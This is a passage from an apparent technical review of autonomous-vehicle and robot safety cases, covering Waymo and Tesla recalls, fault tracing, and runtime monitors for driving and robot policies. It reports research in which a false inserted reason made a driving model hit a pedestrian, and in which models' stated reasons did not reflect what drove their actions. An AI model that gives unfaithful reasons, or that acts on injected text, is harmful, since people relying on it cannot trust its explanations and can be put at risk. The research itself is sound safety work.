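The first of these recalls, from the same month, covered Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus but could drive on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had evidently responded to the bus, so a claim that they detect school buses could be true even if a claim that they wait for children to cross was false. All the recalled cars had received corrected software.

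In May 2026, Waymo recalled cars because of how they handled flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might detect a lane flooded too deeply to drive through and slow down without stopping. The failure again came after detection. By April 20, Waymo had restricted operation in bad weather and updated the cars' maps as an interim remedy. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall listed the full remedy as still under development.

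Restricting operation in bad weather narrows the operational design domain. The safety case then depends less on the claim that the car can handle flooded lanes, because the car should rarely meet one. But it also needs a claim that Waymo can tell when a road might flood and get its cars off it in time. Weather forecasts and maps may support that claim better than a camera can, but it would still fail if a water main burst on a dry day.

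### Waymo leaves the freeways twice

The construction-zone failures were a harder test of Waymo's repairs. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in the Phoenix area, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones once on April 11, 2026 and five times on April 19. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in Phoenix while it worked on a fix. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off freeway lanes. Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere the next day, according to The American Bazaar (2026), and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 cars.

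NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two explanations joined by "and/or". The car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might be "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". These explanations would falsify different claims. In the second case, the car may detect that the lane is closed and still enter it, perhaps because it rates swerving or braking in fast traffic as riskier. More training images of cones would help with the first problem but might not help with the second.

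If the recalled cars carried the validation layer that Waymo described in December, it let through paths into closed lanes 13 times. A check on traffic law should have rejected those paths, but a check on stopping distance would not have, because a closed lane can be physically clear for hundreds of metres before the first worker or machine. Waymo has not published how many such paths the layer rejected, so its miss rate cannot be calculated from the 13 entries.

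The 13 entries were also clustered on just three days. Every car ran much the same software, so a closure that misled one car was likely to mislead the next. For estimating a failure rate, the entries are therefore closer to three independent observations than to 13. A human-driven fleet would produce fewer such clusters, because its drivers don't all tend to make the same mistakes.

From June 16, Waymo updated the software to detect when a car is in a construction zone and to avoid entering one, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). In late July its cars returned to freeways in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Newsradio WOOD 1300's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) says the update improved both scene recognition and routing, which would address both possibilities joined by the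 "and/or".

Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that Waymo recalled 4,488 robotaxis in November after 11 new entries into closed freeway lanes. As of November 28, there was no final fix, and the cars were staying off freeways. The new entries may have a different cause from the old ones, but either way, the claim that Waymo's cars could safely return to freeways was false, or at least premature. Removing freeways from the ODD is the more reliable repair for now, because it doesn't depend on knowing whether the cause is the same.

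### Tesla and poor visibility

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and dust. A driver must supervise FSD in customers' cars at all times. The alleged defect is in what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, which should detect when the camera images are no longer good enough and warn the driver.

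By March 18, 2026, when NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The upgraded investigation covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

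If NHTSA's concerns prove right, the claim that the car recognises when it has left its operational design domain (ODD) and hands over in time is false. Suppose a Tesla is travelling at 30 metres per second, the software takes 1 second to recognise fog and half a second to issue a warning, and the driver takes 2 seconds to respond. The car covers 105 metres before the driver brakes, and at 7 m/s² it needs another 64 metres to stop. If the driver can see only 100 metres in the fog, even this prompt warning is too late to avoid a stationary lorry. The car would have to slow down before it detected anything in the way.

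Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. Tesla has also said that a newer method of processing raw camera data eliminates the problem of glare, but in March NHTSA did not know which cars had it.

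Not all nine crashes are evidence against end-to-end driving. The fatal crash, on November 28, 2023, probably involved an older design, since Nebot and Berrio Perez date Tesla's move to a single network to version 12, released in 2024. The investigation also concerns a warning system and a car that relies only on cameras. A modular stack with the same cameras would have faced the same glare, and an end-to-end network with radar might have tracked the vehicle ahead.

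In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for much of what a safety case should already contain. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks which low-visibility conditions FSD can't recognise, how long each step takes from when visibility is first obscured to when the driver is alerted, and which software version was running in each of the nine crashes. It also asks for every message about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception. The investigation had not led to a recall when NHTSA sent the request.

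### Tesla and traffic law

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation, into reported traffic violations by FSD in good visibility. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) lists 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Many of the reports are owner complaints that NHTSA had not yet verified.

The reports mostly describe cars going through red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. In six crashes, a Tesla with FSD engaged entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of these crashes caused injuries. At least some of the cars had apparently stopped completely, then set off while the light was still red. Other reports describe cars crossing double yellow lines, turning past wrong-way signs, or going straight from a lane marked for turning.

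A behavioural safety case for FSD would need to claim that the car waits at red lights and, because a person supervises, that the driver can correct the car when it doesn't. A car that sets off from a standstill against a red light may be in the junction before the driver's foot reaches the brake, so NHTSA is examining whether FSD's unexpected movements leave the driver enough time to intervene. If they don't, Tesla can't rely on the driver as an answer to every defeater about the network.

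Several red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there. Engineers can test a fix for a repeatable failure in the place where the failure occurs, but a fix for one junction supports a claim only about that junction. To extend the claim to other junctions, Tesla would have to know what was unusual about Joppa, such as the position of the lights, and show that FSD now handles that feature elsewhere.

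In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla how FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). No recall had followed by late 2026, and NHTSA has not assigned a cause. FSD could run a red light because it misreads the light, reads the light for a neighbouring lane, or copies human drivers who set off early.

The evidence against Tesla's driverless robotaxis is thinner. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that the robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, and the petitioner supported the allegation with three links to videos. NHTSA had not yet decided whether to grant the petition. A separate audit, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), examines how Tesla certified a robotaxi without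 a steering wheel or pedals and does not allege any driving failure.

### The death on Interstate 80

At about 2:35 a.m. on October 22, 2026, a Tesla travelling at about 70 mph hit and killed Domingo Gonzales, 71, on Interstate 80 in Vallejo, California. Gonzales had walked from the right shoulder across the traffic lanes. At least one other vehicle then struck him and did not stop. The Tesla's driver told police that FSD was on.

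Dashcam video shows the Tesla braking and steering left after Gonzales entered its path. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, credits these actions to the system. *特斯拉美国FSD再陷致命事故* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cautions that the video alone cannot show that the system recognised the danger correctly, and that the information about FSD came mainly from the driver. As of November 5, the California Highway Patrol had published no findings from the car's data and had not determined who was responsible.

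At 70 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 70 metres to stop, even with no reaction time. Whether the collision was avoidable therefore depends on when Gonzales became visible and when the braking began. If FSD was driving and the cameras had him in view for several seconds, the crash would be evidence against a safety claim about pedestrians on unlit fast roads. If he came into view only at the last moment, the question would instead be how fast the car should drive at night. At present, the crash does not disprove any particular claim about end-to-end driving.

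Other recent Tesla crashes are just as hard to use as evidence. Earlier in October, a Tesla entered a four-lane closure on the same interstate near Fairfield and crashed, injuring two officers. The driver said he was asleep while using driver assistance, but *Tesla Driver Said He Was Asleep Before I-80 Crash Injured Two Officers* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that reports differ on whether FSD was active. In New Jersey, a Tesla crossed a motorway median and killed Phillip Eastman. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data showed driver assistance was engaged, but details were redacted.

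Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deaths, again categorized as "Autopilot or FSD". Autopilot is Tesla's simpler driver-assistance product. This combined category may be adequate for counting deaths involving Tesla's driver assistance, but it can't be used to judge an end-to-end policy, because nobody outside Tesla can tell how many of the crashes involved one.

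### The same failures in a warehouse

None of these cases involves a warehouse, factory or humanoid robot, so they are evidence about robots only by analogy, though some of the analogies are close. The modular warehouse robot's detector might label a person carrying a large bin first as a person, then as a trolley, and then as a person again. If its tracker restarted with each new label, it would make the same error as Uber's. Engineers could test for this by feeding the tracker a correct sequence of positions with changing labels.

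The Cruise case matters more for a robot with an arm. Once the robot has touched somebody, stopping may not be safe. If the arm has pinned a worker against a rack, holding still could prolong the injury. If somebody's foot is under a wheel, driving off could worsen the injury. The safety case therefore needs a claim about what the robot does after contact, and evidence that the robot can either tell these situations apart or respond in a way that suits both, such as letting the arm go slack while the wheels stay locked.

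A closed aisle resembles a closed freeway lane. If a supervisor puts two cones across an aisle because somebody is working on a ladder at the far end, the gap between the cones may still be wide enough for the robot. The laser scanner finds nobody within stopping distance, so the checker doesn't stop the robot from entering. Because a ladder's thin legs are hard to detect, the robot might reach the ladder before the scanner detects it. The safety cases for both the modular robot and the VLA need a claim that the robot stays out of closed aisles. The more dependable fix may be for the supervisor to mark the aisle as closed on the robot's map.

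Poor visibility is easier to manage in the warehouse because the robot doesn't need a driver to react within two seconds. If glare from the loading door blinds its cameras, it can slow to a crawl at once. It still has to detect the glare, and NHTSA suspects that FSD is bad at this kind of detection.

### Why the records do not rank the designs

| Case | Design in use | Claim in doubt | Repair and latest status |
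|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Modular, with a human operator | The system predicts the path of anyone on the road, and the operator catches its errors | Kept tracking history, allowed harder braking, restored Volvo's safety systems |
| Cruise, 2023 | Modular, driverless | After a collision, the car reaches a safe state | Recall; software keeps the car stationary |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | In transition to a hybrid | The car waits until the bus has finished | Recall; software updated |
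| Waymo, floods, 2026 | Probably hybrid | The car stops for a flooded lane it has detected | Weather limits and maps; full remedy in development at recall |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Probably hybrid | The car recognises closed lanes and stays out | First update did not end the problem; off freeways in late November |
| Tesla, poor visibility | Cameras only; some crashes probably predate end-to-end FSD | The car detects lost visibility and warns in time | Partial updates; engineering analysis open |
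| Tesla, traffic law | FSD, supervised; versions vary | The car obeys signals and lane markings, and the driver can correct it | Action at one junction; no recall by late 2026 |
| Interstate 80, 2026 | FSD, according to the driver | None established | Police investigation open in early November |

Counting the rows is a poor way to compare the designs, because supervision alone can reverse their ranking. If a controller makes *e* dangerous errors per million miles and a human driver catches a share *c* of them, the crash rate is *e* × (1 − *c*). Suppose a supervised controller makes 100 such errors and its drivers catch 99%, while a driverless controller makes two, with no driver to catch them. The supervised cars have one crash per million miles and the driverless cars have two, although the driverless controller makes one-fiftieth as many errors.

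Waymo's and Tesla's cars also have different sensors. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and cameras, while Tesla's have only cameras. If Waymo's cars crash less in fog, the extra sensors could explain it regardless of the software design. The cars also drive on different roads. Tesla owners can use FSD almost anywhere, while Waymo chooses its cities and can withdraw from freeways overnight.

The figures also cover different kinds of events. Waymo's 13 entries into construction zones are driving errors, whether or not anyone was hurt, whereas NHTSA's nine poor-visibility cases are crashes. In its July request, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it, so a crash is included even if the driver took over 10 seconds earlier. That rule sensibly captures late handovers, but a company that counted only crashes with the software still engaged would report a lower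 number from the same events.

Companies also differ in how fully they disclose failures. Waymo owns its cars and knows which software each one runs. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting in some periods. A company that finds and reports more of its failures can look worse than one that misses them. The legal duty to report also depends on the type of system.

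In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage totals since July 2024, separated into FSD, Autopilot and manual driving. Dividing Tesla's crash counts by those totals could give a crash rate for each driving mode. The rates still could not show how the same cars would have performed with a modular stack. That comparison would require running both designs with the same sensors, on the same roads, and under the same rules for supervision and reporting.

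## Can the cause of a failure be found and repaired?

After a robot hits somebody, its developer has to find the cause, fix it, and show that the fix removes the danger without creating another. Supporters of modular stacks say one of the main advantages of the design is that engineers can trace a failure to a module and repair it there. Critics reply that which module is blamed often depends on where the designers happened to draw the interfaces.

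*NovaPlan* (2026), which describes a modular system for long robot-arm tasks, assigns each failed action to the first stage whose output the next stage cannot reliably use. Under this rule, the module that tracks objects in 3D had a failure rate of 20.0%, and the depth-estimation module had a rate of 12.9%. The rule is sensible, but it is a convention. When distorted depth leads to an unusable track, the failure is assigned to depth estimation, though an engineer who thinks a good tracker should tolerate some distortion would assign it to the tracker.

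Sometimes every module is partly at fault, and none makes up for the others' mistakes. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) discusses a program that captioned a photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake". Its detector had listed a blender that wasn't there, though with low confidence. Its language model turned the list into an implausible sentence, and its ranking component did not reject it.

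### Replaying the log with one output corrected

To test which module caused a failure, engineers first replay the recorded sensor data through the software that was running and check that the failure recurs. They then replace one module's output with the true value, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the failure disappears. Once the robot behaves differently, the recorded data no longer matches what its sensors would have recorded, so the rest of the replay needs a simulator.

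*MoDitector* (2025) automates this in the CARLA driving simulator, which supplies the true positions. Correcting the module it identified as the cause prevented the failure in 89.2% of perception cases, 89.3% of prediction cases, and all planning and control cases. The planning and control results are weak evidence that those modules were at fault. A planner has no single correct output, so immediate braking served as the "correct" output for both modules. Braking at once will avoid many collisions, including some that began with a perception error such as a missed pedestrian.

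Any module late in the chain poses a similar problem. If engineers replace the warehouse tracker's output with the ground truth, they also correct the detector's errors. To test only the tracker, they have to supply what a correct tracker would have produced from the detections it received, which requires a specification of the tracker.

The warehouse robot's detector and tracker together have 0.45 seconds to report a person who appears 4.5 metres ahead and walks towards the robot. The detector may report the person late, and the tracker may then wait a few more frames before it reports the person, so that a single false detection doesn't stop the robot. The table shows three strikes with different delays.

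| Strike | Detector's delay | Tracker's delay | Total | Only the detector corrected | Only the tracker corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 s | 0.1 s | 0.7 s | 0.1 s: robot stops | 0.6 s: strike |
| B | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 0.6 s | 0.3 s: robot stops | 0.3 s: robot stops |
| C | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 0.5 s: strike | 0.5 s: strike |

Strike A has one cause, the slow detector. In strike B, correcting either module prevents the strike, so there is no single cause. Preventing strike C requires correcting both modules, so an engineer who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was at fault.

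A contract between the modules can settle which module is at fault for strike B. If the contract gives the detector 0.4 seconds, the tracker has only 0.05 seconds left and is at fault. If it gives the detector 0.1 seconds and the tracker 0.3, the detector is at fault, even though the log is the same. The critics are right that blame depends on the interfaces. But whatever the contract, the replay shows that either of two changes would have prevented the strike.

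Researchers have mostly tested automated tools on failures with a known cause. *ACAV* (2024) analyses recordings of simulated accidents involving Apollo, Baidu's driving software. In a test on 1,206 recordings with deliberately inserted faults, it identified the causal events in 96.44% of accidents triggered by prediction errors and 85.73% of those triggered by planning errors. *ROCAS* (2024) replays accidents in simulation and changes how other road users behave. Its evaluation counts a diagnosis as correct if the tool finds a misconfiguration already known to be the cause. Such tests reveal little about how well these tools would diagnose strikes like B and C, which have no single right answer to score a diagnosis against.

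### Looking inside a single network

A single end-to-end policy has no detector output for engineers to replace. They can add a decoder that displays objects and lanes, but a kneeling man who is missing from the display may still have influenced the path. The display suggests where to look for the cause of a failure. To confirm the cause, engineers have to change something and rerun the network.

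The input is the easiest thing to change. Engineers could edit the recorded images so that the kneeling man is standing and everything else stays the same. If the robot then stops, his posture contributed to the strike. This test identifies a condition that triggers the failure, but not the part of the network responsible.

The edits also have to be clean, or the network may react to traces of the original. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) removed objects from recorded driving scenes using a tool that also erases shadows and reflections. They discarded edits that left clues, such as the red glow of a deleted car's tail lights.

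For robot arms, some recent work locates the moment of failure instead. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) uses a vision-language model to find the earliest point in a video at which a task went wrong. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) looked for the first departure from an ideal movement in each of 180 failures. It attributed roughly 75% of the failures to task-level issues and 25% to the model, including 9% to misaligned perception. Because these labels come from event traces, gripper contacts and camera views, "perception" describes a kind of mistake, and engineers may not be able to find a matching part to repair in a jointly trained network.

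### CW-Net puts named concepts before the decision

MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional tested another approach, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), on a real car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) reports the test. The planner is a neural network that receives a description of the scene from a separate perception module, so the study covers a learned planner but not a complete end-to-end policy.

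The original planner learned from 80 hours of expert driving. It generates 146 candidate paths, scores each for how closely it resembles human driving, and follows the one with the highest score. CW-Net replaces the final scoring layer with two parts. The first assigns values to eight or ten named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second scores the path from those values alone. The researchers froze the rest of the network and trained the two parts to recognise the concepts and to choose the same paths as the original planner. The researchers call the explanations "causally faithful" because the score depends only on the concept values.

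In simulation, the new planner's driving scores differed from the original's by less than 1%. On average, CW-Net recognised 77% of the cases in which a concept applied, but only 23% of its positive reports were correct. Kenny and colleagues argue that inaccurate concepts can still be useful because they may reveal what the planner has failed to learn.

On a private track, the car surprised its safety driver in three ways:

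- It kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the "close to another vehicle" reading was high. When the driver moved the car away from some parked cars, the reading fell and the car drove on.
- It stopped beside a traffic cone. The "approaching stopped vehicle" reading peaked just before each stop, although no vehicle was there. The researchers removed the cone, and the car still stopped in the same place.
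- It stopped reliably for a cyclist, but the "close to cyclist" reading stayed below 1%. The engineers later found that nobody had set up the planner to receive cyclists from the perception module. It had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a backup system had braked.

The cone test is the best example of tracing, because the researchers used the reading to form a hypothesis and then tested it. Tomov (2026) writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the explanation helped them "ultimately resolve" the problem, but does not describe the repair. The pick-up test used a simpler variant in which the concepts do not feed into the score, so faithfulness is not guaranteed. In the cyclist test, a badly trained concept could have produced the same low reading, and the engineers had to inspect the planner's inputs to find the fault.

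In Las Vegas, the safety driver drove manually while CW-Net ran in the background. Later, 100 people watched replays online. In surprising situations, those who saw the explanations were better at identifying what the planner was using (by 1.29 standard deviations), why the car acted as it did (1.00) and what it would do next (0.61). This is good evidence that the concepts help people understand a car, but weaker evidence that they help engineers isolate faults.

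The claim of faithfulness is also open to doubt. MIT News reported in March 2026 that concept models sometimes use information outside their named concepts, a problem called information leakage. CW-Net's concept values are continuous, so small differences between them could carry details that the names don't mention. Leakage would help explain how a small number of inaccurate concepts can reproduce the original planner's choices among 146 paths.

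### Stated reasons may not be the real ones

Many driving VLAs write a reason, such as slowing down for a pedestrian, before they produce a path. An engineer can look for the mistake in that text only if the path follows from it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes models that produce the text and the path from the same visual features, with no explicit link between the two, because lengthy written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving.

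In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested three models at Uber by replacing the text while keeping the images the same. One model, ORION, a research VLA trained on data from CARLA, usually sped up or slowed down as its text indicated. On an empty road, inserting a passage that ORION had once written before braking shortened the planned path at 81.9% of steps. The same words in random order shortened it at 81.4% of steps, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it at 90.4%. ORION's text and path therefore seem to agree usually because both respond to the same images.

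Alpamayo 1.5, which NVIDIA trained partly to make its actions match its reasons, did respond to the meaning of inserted text. On an empty road, text about a car ahead made it travel 20.1 metres less than usual over 5.9 seconds. With a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text saying that the road was clear, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. The same text had no effect when there was a stopped car in the lane. Without the inserted text, the model stopped every time. Reasons that affect how the car drives are more useful for tracing a failure, but they also allow one false sentence to cause a crash.

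Other studies of the same model, Alpamayo 1.5, found a weaker link between its stated reasons and its path. Using recordings of real driving, Manalu and colleagues found that rewriting the model's stated decision moved its path only 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted contradictory reasons, including emergency braking and aggressive acceleration, and found no measurable effect on the path.

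The images may explain part of the disagreement. Alpamayo learned from images of real roads, and Nguyen and colleagues warned that CARLA's artificial images probably weakened the model's vision and exaggerated the influence of the text. *CausalDriveBench* concludes that current driving VLAs produce their reasoning in parallel with the path. But Alpamayo's path generator receives the text, so it may have learned to give the text little weight when the images are clear.

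Even a reason that matches the action may not explain it. When AutoVLA, another research model, generated text describing a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. Yet Manalu and colleagues found that changing the recommendation in its reasons affected the path much less than deleting the reasons. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly less than half. Some of those mismatches may be harmless, since a car that moves slightly right within its lane on a left-hand bend can still end up to the left of where it started.

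Further training can improve a model's driving without improving the reasons it writes for its actions. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. The paths often improved even when the reasons stayed the same or got worse. The researchers then trained a planner with a critic that rewards reasons for fitting the scene, each other and the action. Its faithfulness score was 4% higher than that of a method that rewards only agreement between reason and action. They acknowledge that such consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because a network can write consistent reasons and still compute its path in some other way.

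### Hazard analysis without a parts list

Engineers also try to predict failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the components, the ways each could fail, and the consequences. In fault tree analysis (FTA), they start from a harm and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An end-to-end policy would normally appear in a fault tree as a single box.

In *HySAFE-AI*, Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) divide the box into the network's main blocks. Their example combines parts of two published driving models, GAIA-2 and GenAD. The list includes the training data, the trajectory planner and the latent denoiser, which cleans up the network's internal representation of the scene. For each entry, they choose failure modes typical of AI, such as hallucination, and match them to standard FMEA terms such as "incorrect value". The warehouse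 VLA's shortage of examples of kneeling people can then be listed under training data, even though no block is broken.

Experts score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores into a risk number. Four of the eight entries are:

| Element | Failure | Severity × frequency × detection | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent denoiser, at reduced precision | Imaginary obstacles | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 | 63 |
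| Attention over time | Wrong forecasts of other road users in bad weather | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 | 63 |
| Training data | No recent kinds of vehicle, such as e-scooters | 9 × 6 × 4 = 216 | 54 |
| Trajectory planner | Physically impossible manoeuvres | 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 | 50 |

Many of the mitigations follow the doer-checker pattern, with checks for unfamiliar inputs or physically impossible paths. In the fault tree, these checks replace single points of failure with combinations of failures that must occur together. But every reduction in the table comes from lowering the detection score to 1, while severity and frequency stay the same. The fall from 252 to 63 therefore rests on expert judgement that the check will nearly always work, and Pitale and colleagues give no test results to support it.

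The analysis also doesn't make every block testable by itself, because a block in a jointly trained network usually has no specification of its own. Engineers can, however, separately test the effect of reduced precision, which means storing the network's numbers with fewer digits to save memory. They can rerun a recording with the same network at full precision, and if a falsely detected pedestrian disappears, the rounding contributed to the error. Substitution can work inside a single network wherever engineers have a better version of one part.

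### What a repair disturbs

Strike B had two possible repairs. Engineers could make the tracker pass on every detection immediately. The robot would then stop in time, but the tracker would no longer filter out false alarms. If the detector falsely reported a person in one of every 1,000 frames, then at ten frames a second the robot would stop unnecessarily about 36 times an hour. Engineers could instead lower the confidence the detector needs to report a person. This would also cause more false alarms, but the tracker would still remove the isolated ones. The detector may therefore be the better place for the repair, even if the tracker is at fault under the contract.

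Making a module more accurate can also make the robot less safe. Suppose the old detector placed people 20 centimetres too near, and engineers adjusted the planner until the robot kept a comfortable distance. Correcting the detector would then bring the robot 20 centimetres closer to people. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), the original study of the captioning program, identifies such effects as one reason it is hard to blame individual components. It also found that improving the ranking component helped more than improving another component, contrary to the designers' assumption.

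When designers of a modular controller retrain its detector, they can at least see where the change enters the rest of the system. Retraining may change the detector's response to anybody, including people in plain view, but it does not change the planner. The designers can run the old and new detectors on every stored recording and examine the frames in which the lists of people differ.

If engineers retrain the warehouse VLA with more images of kneeling people, any of its movements may change. It might start stopping for sacks on the floor, or hold its arm differently near low shelves. Engineers can compare the old and new movements on the same recordings, but they can't easily tell whether a change comes from what the robot recognises or how it responds. Pitale and colleagues want developers to ensure that an updated model does not perform worse, as part of keeping the training data current.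 An average score is not enough to show this, because a new version that fixes 50 scenes with kneeling people and spoils ten others has a better average, even if the robot could now hit somebody in one of those ten.

Developers can freeze most of the network and retrain only the last few layers, as Kenny and colleagues did with a driving planner. The planner's driving hardly changed, but they had trained the new layers to copy the old planner, whereas a repair has to change the behaviour in some scenes. The last layers affect every movement the robot makes, so retraining them could also change its behaviour in other scenes. The developers could train the VLA to copy its old behaviour except near kneeling people, but they would then have to decide whether the exception includes someone bending down to tie a shoelace.

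## What a runtime monitor can catch in each design

Engineers can repair only the failures they know about, so a safety case may rely on a runtime monitor for the rest. The monitor watches the controller in operation and triggers a safer action when the robot is about to break a limit. The checkers that Waymo and GM put behind their learned drivers are one kind of monitor. What a monitor can detect depends partly on what the controller exposes.

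In the modular warehouse robot, a monitor can read the detector's confidence in each person it detects, detect when the tracker loses someone in an open aisle, and compare the object list with a laser scan. It can also check the assumptions in the contracts between modules, such as the light level. In the single-policy version, a monitor can read the input images, the output movements, and the network's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute in between. The activations aren't labelled with concepts such as "person", so engineers have to learn from examples which patterns precede a failure.

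In both designs, a monitor can also watch the flow of data and the model's response time, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends. Response time matters because a late braking command lengthens the stopping distance.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

The simplest learned monitors flag inputs unlike the training data. Engineers run the training data through the network, fit a statistical model to the resulting activations, and score each new input by how improbable its activations are under that model. Inputs may change suddenly, as when the lights fail in a warehouse, or too slowly for the change to show in any single image, so the monitor has to compare data over both short and long periods.

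A controller can handle an unfamiliar input well. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether unfamiliarity predicts failure in VAD, an end-to-end driving network, using recorded drives. They counted a plan as a failure if it strayed more than 2 metres on average from the human driver's path or would have hit another road user. They scored monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success. A perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A monitor that measured unfamiliarity in the camera features scored 0.500, and one that measured it in VAD's bird's-eye view of the scene scored 0.526.

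The same method did better on LaneSegNet, a lane-mapping network, where it scored 0.729 at predicting inaccurate maps. This is possibly because unusual-looking roads are hard to map, whereas a planner can make mistakes on an ordinary bend. Unfamiliarity may therefore be more useful for monitoring a perception module than for monitoring a whole driving policy, though this comparison covers only two networks.

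Unfamiliar inputs are harder to define for VLAs, because many are built on models trained on huge collections of internet images that robot developers cannot inspect. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, ask what it would mean for an input to fall outside the distribution of the internet. The internet images behind the warehouse VLA probably include many kneeling people, but its robot training data contain almost none. The monitor could therefore classify a kneeling man as familiar even though the robot has never learned to stop for him. If engineers compare inputs only with the robot data, the monitor may flag him, but it may also flag every new colour of bin.

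### Predicting that a task will fail

A monitor can also predict failure directly. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that uses a VLA's internal features to estimate the likelihood that the current task will fail. The detector was trained on successful and failed runs, then tested on tasks it had not seen.

Monitors can also check the policy's actions. Many VLAs plan a chunk of movements, carry out the first part, and plan again, so successive chunks overlap. If one chunk moves the gripper to the left of a bin and the next moves it to the right, the inconsistency may be a sign of failure. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines this consistency check with a check for unlikely activations, and needs no examples of failure. But a robot can fail while behaving consistently, such as by pushing steadily against a shelf. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore uses separate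 detectors for erratic behaviour and for steady behaviour that makes no progress.

All these scores need an alarm threshold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a common method called conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from successful runs:

threshold at time *t* = average score of successful runs at time *t* + margin at time *t*

Engineers choose the margin so that only a small share of successful runs, say 5%, would cross the threshold. This limits false alarms as long as new runs resemble the old ones, but it does not determine how many failures the monitor catches.

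In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared several signals for detecting failures in four VLAs that performed simulated kitchen tasks from reworded instructions. Their own monitor measures how much of the VLA's attention falls on the objects named in the instruction, on other objects and on the gripper. It compares the pattern over time with a successful run, allowing for differences in speed, and stops the robot if the two differ for three seconds. The table shows the percentage of failed runs stopped using each signal. In every case, the monitors also stopped 3–5% of successful runs.

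| Signal | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, compared with a successful run | 87 | 87 | 96 | 100 |
| Movements, compared with a successful run | 72 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Learned predictor reading activations | 73 | 100 | 80 | 82 |
| Consistency of action chunks | Unavailable | 93 | 88 | 82 |
| The policy's own uncertainty | 15 | Unavailable | 60 | 91 |
| Unfamiliar attention pattern | 57 | 53 | 44 | 55 |

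No signal is best for every policy, and a signal that works on one can be nearly useless on another. A safety case therefore needs evidence of how well the monitor works on the controller it will watch. The samples are also small. The 100% for π0.5 is based on 11 failures, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as low as 76%.

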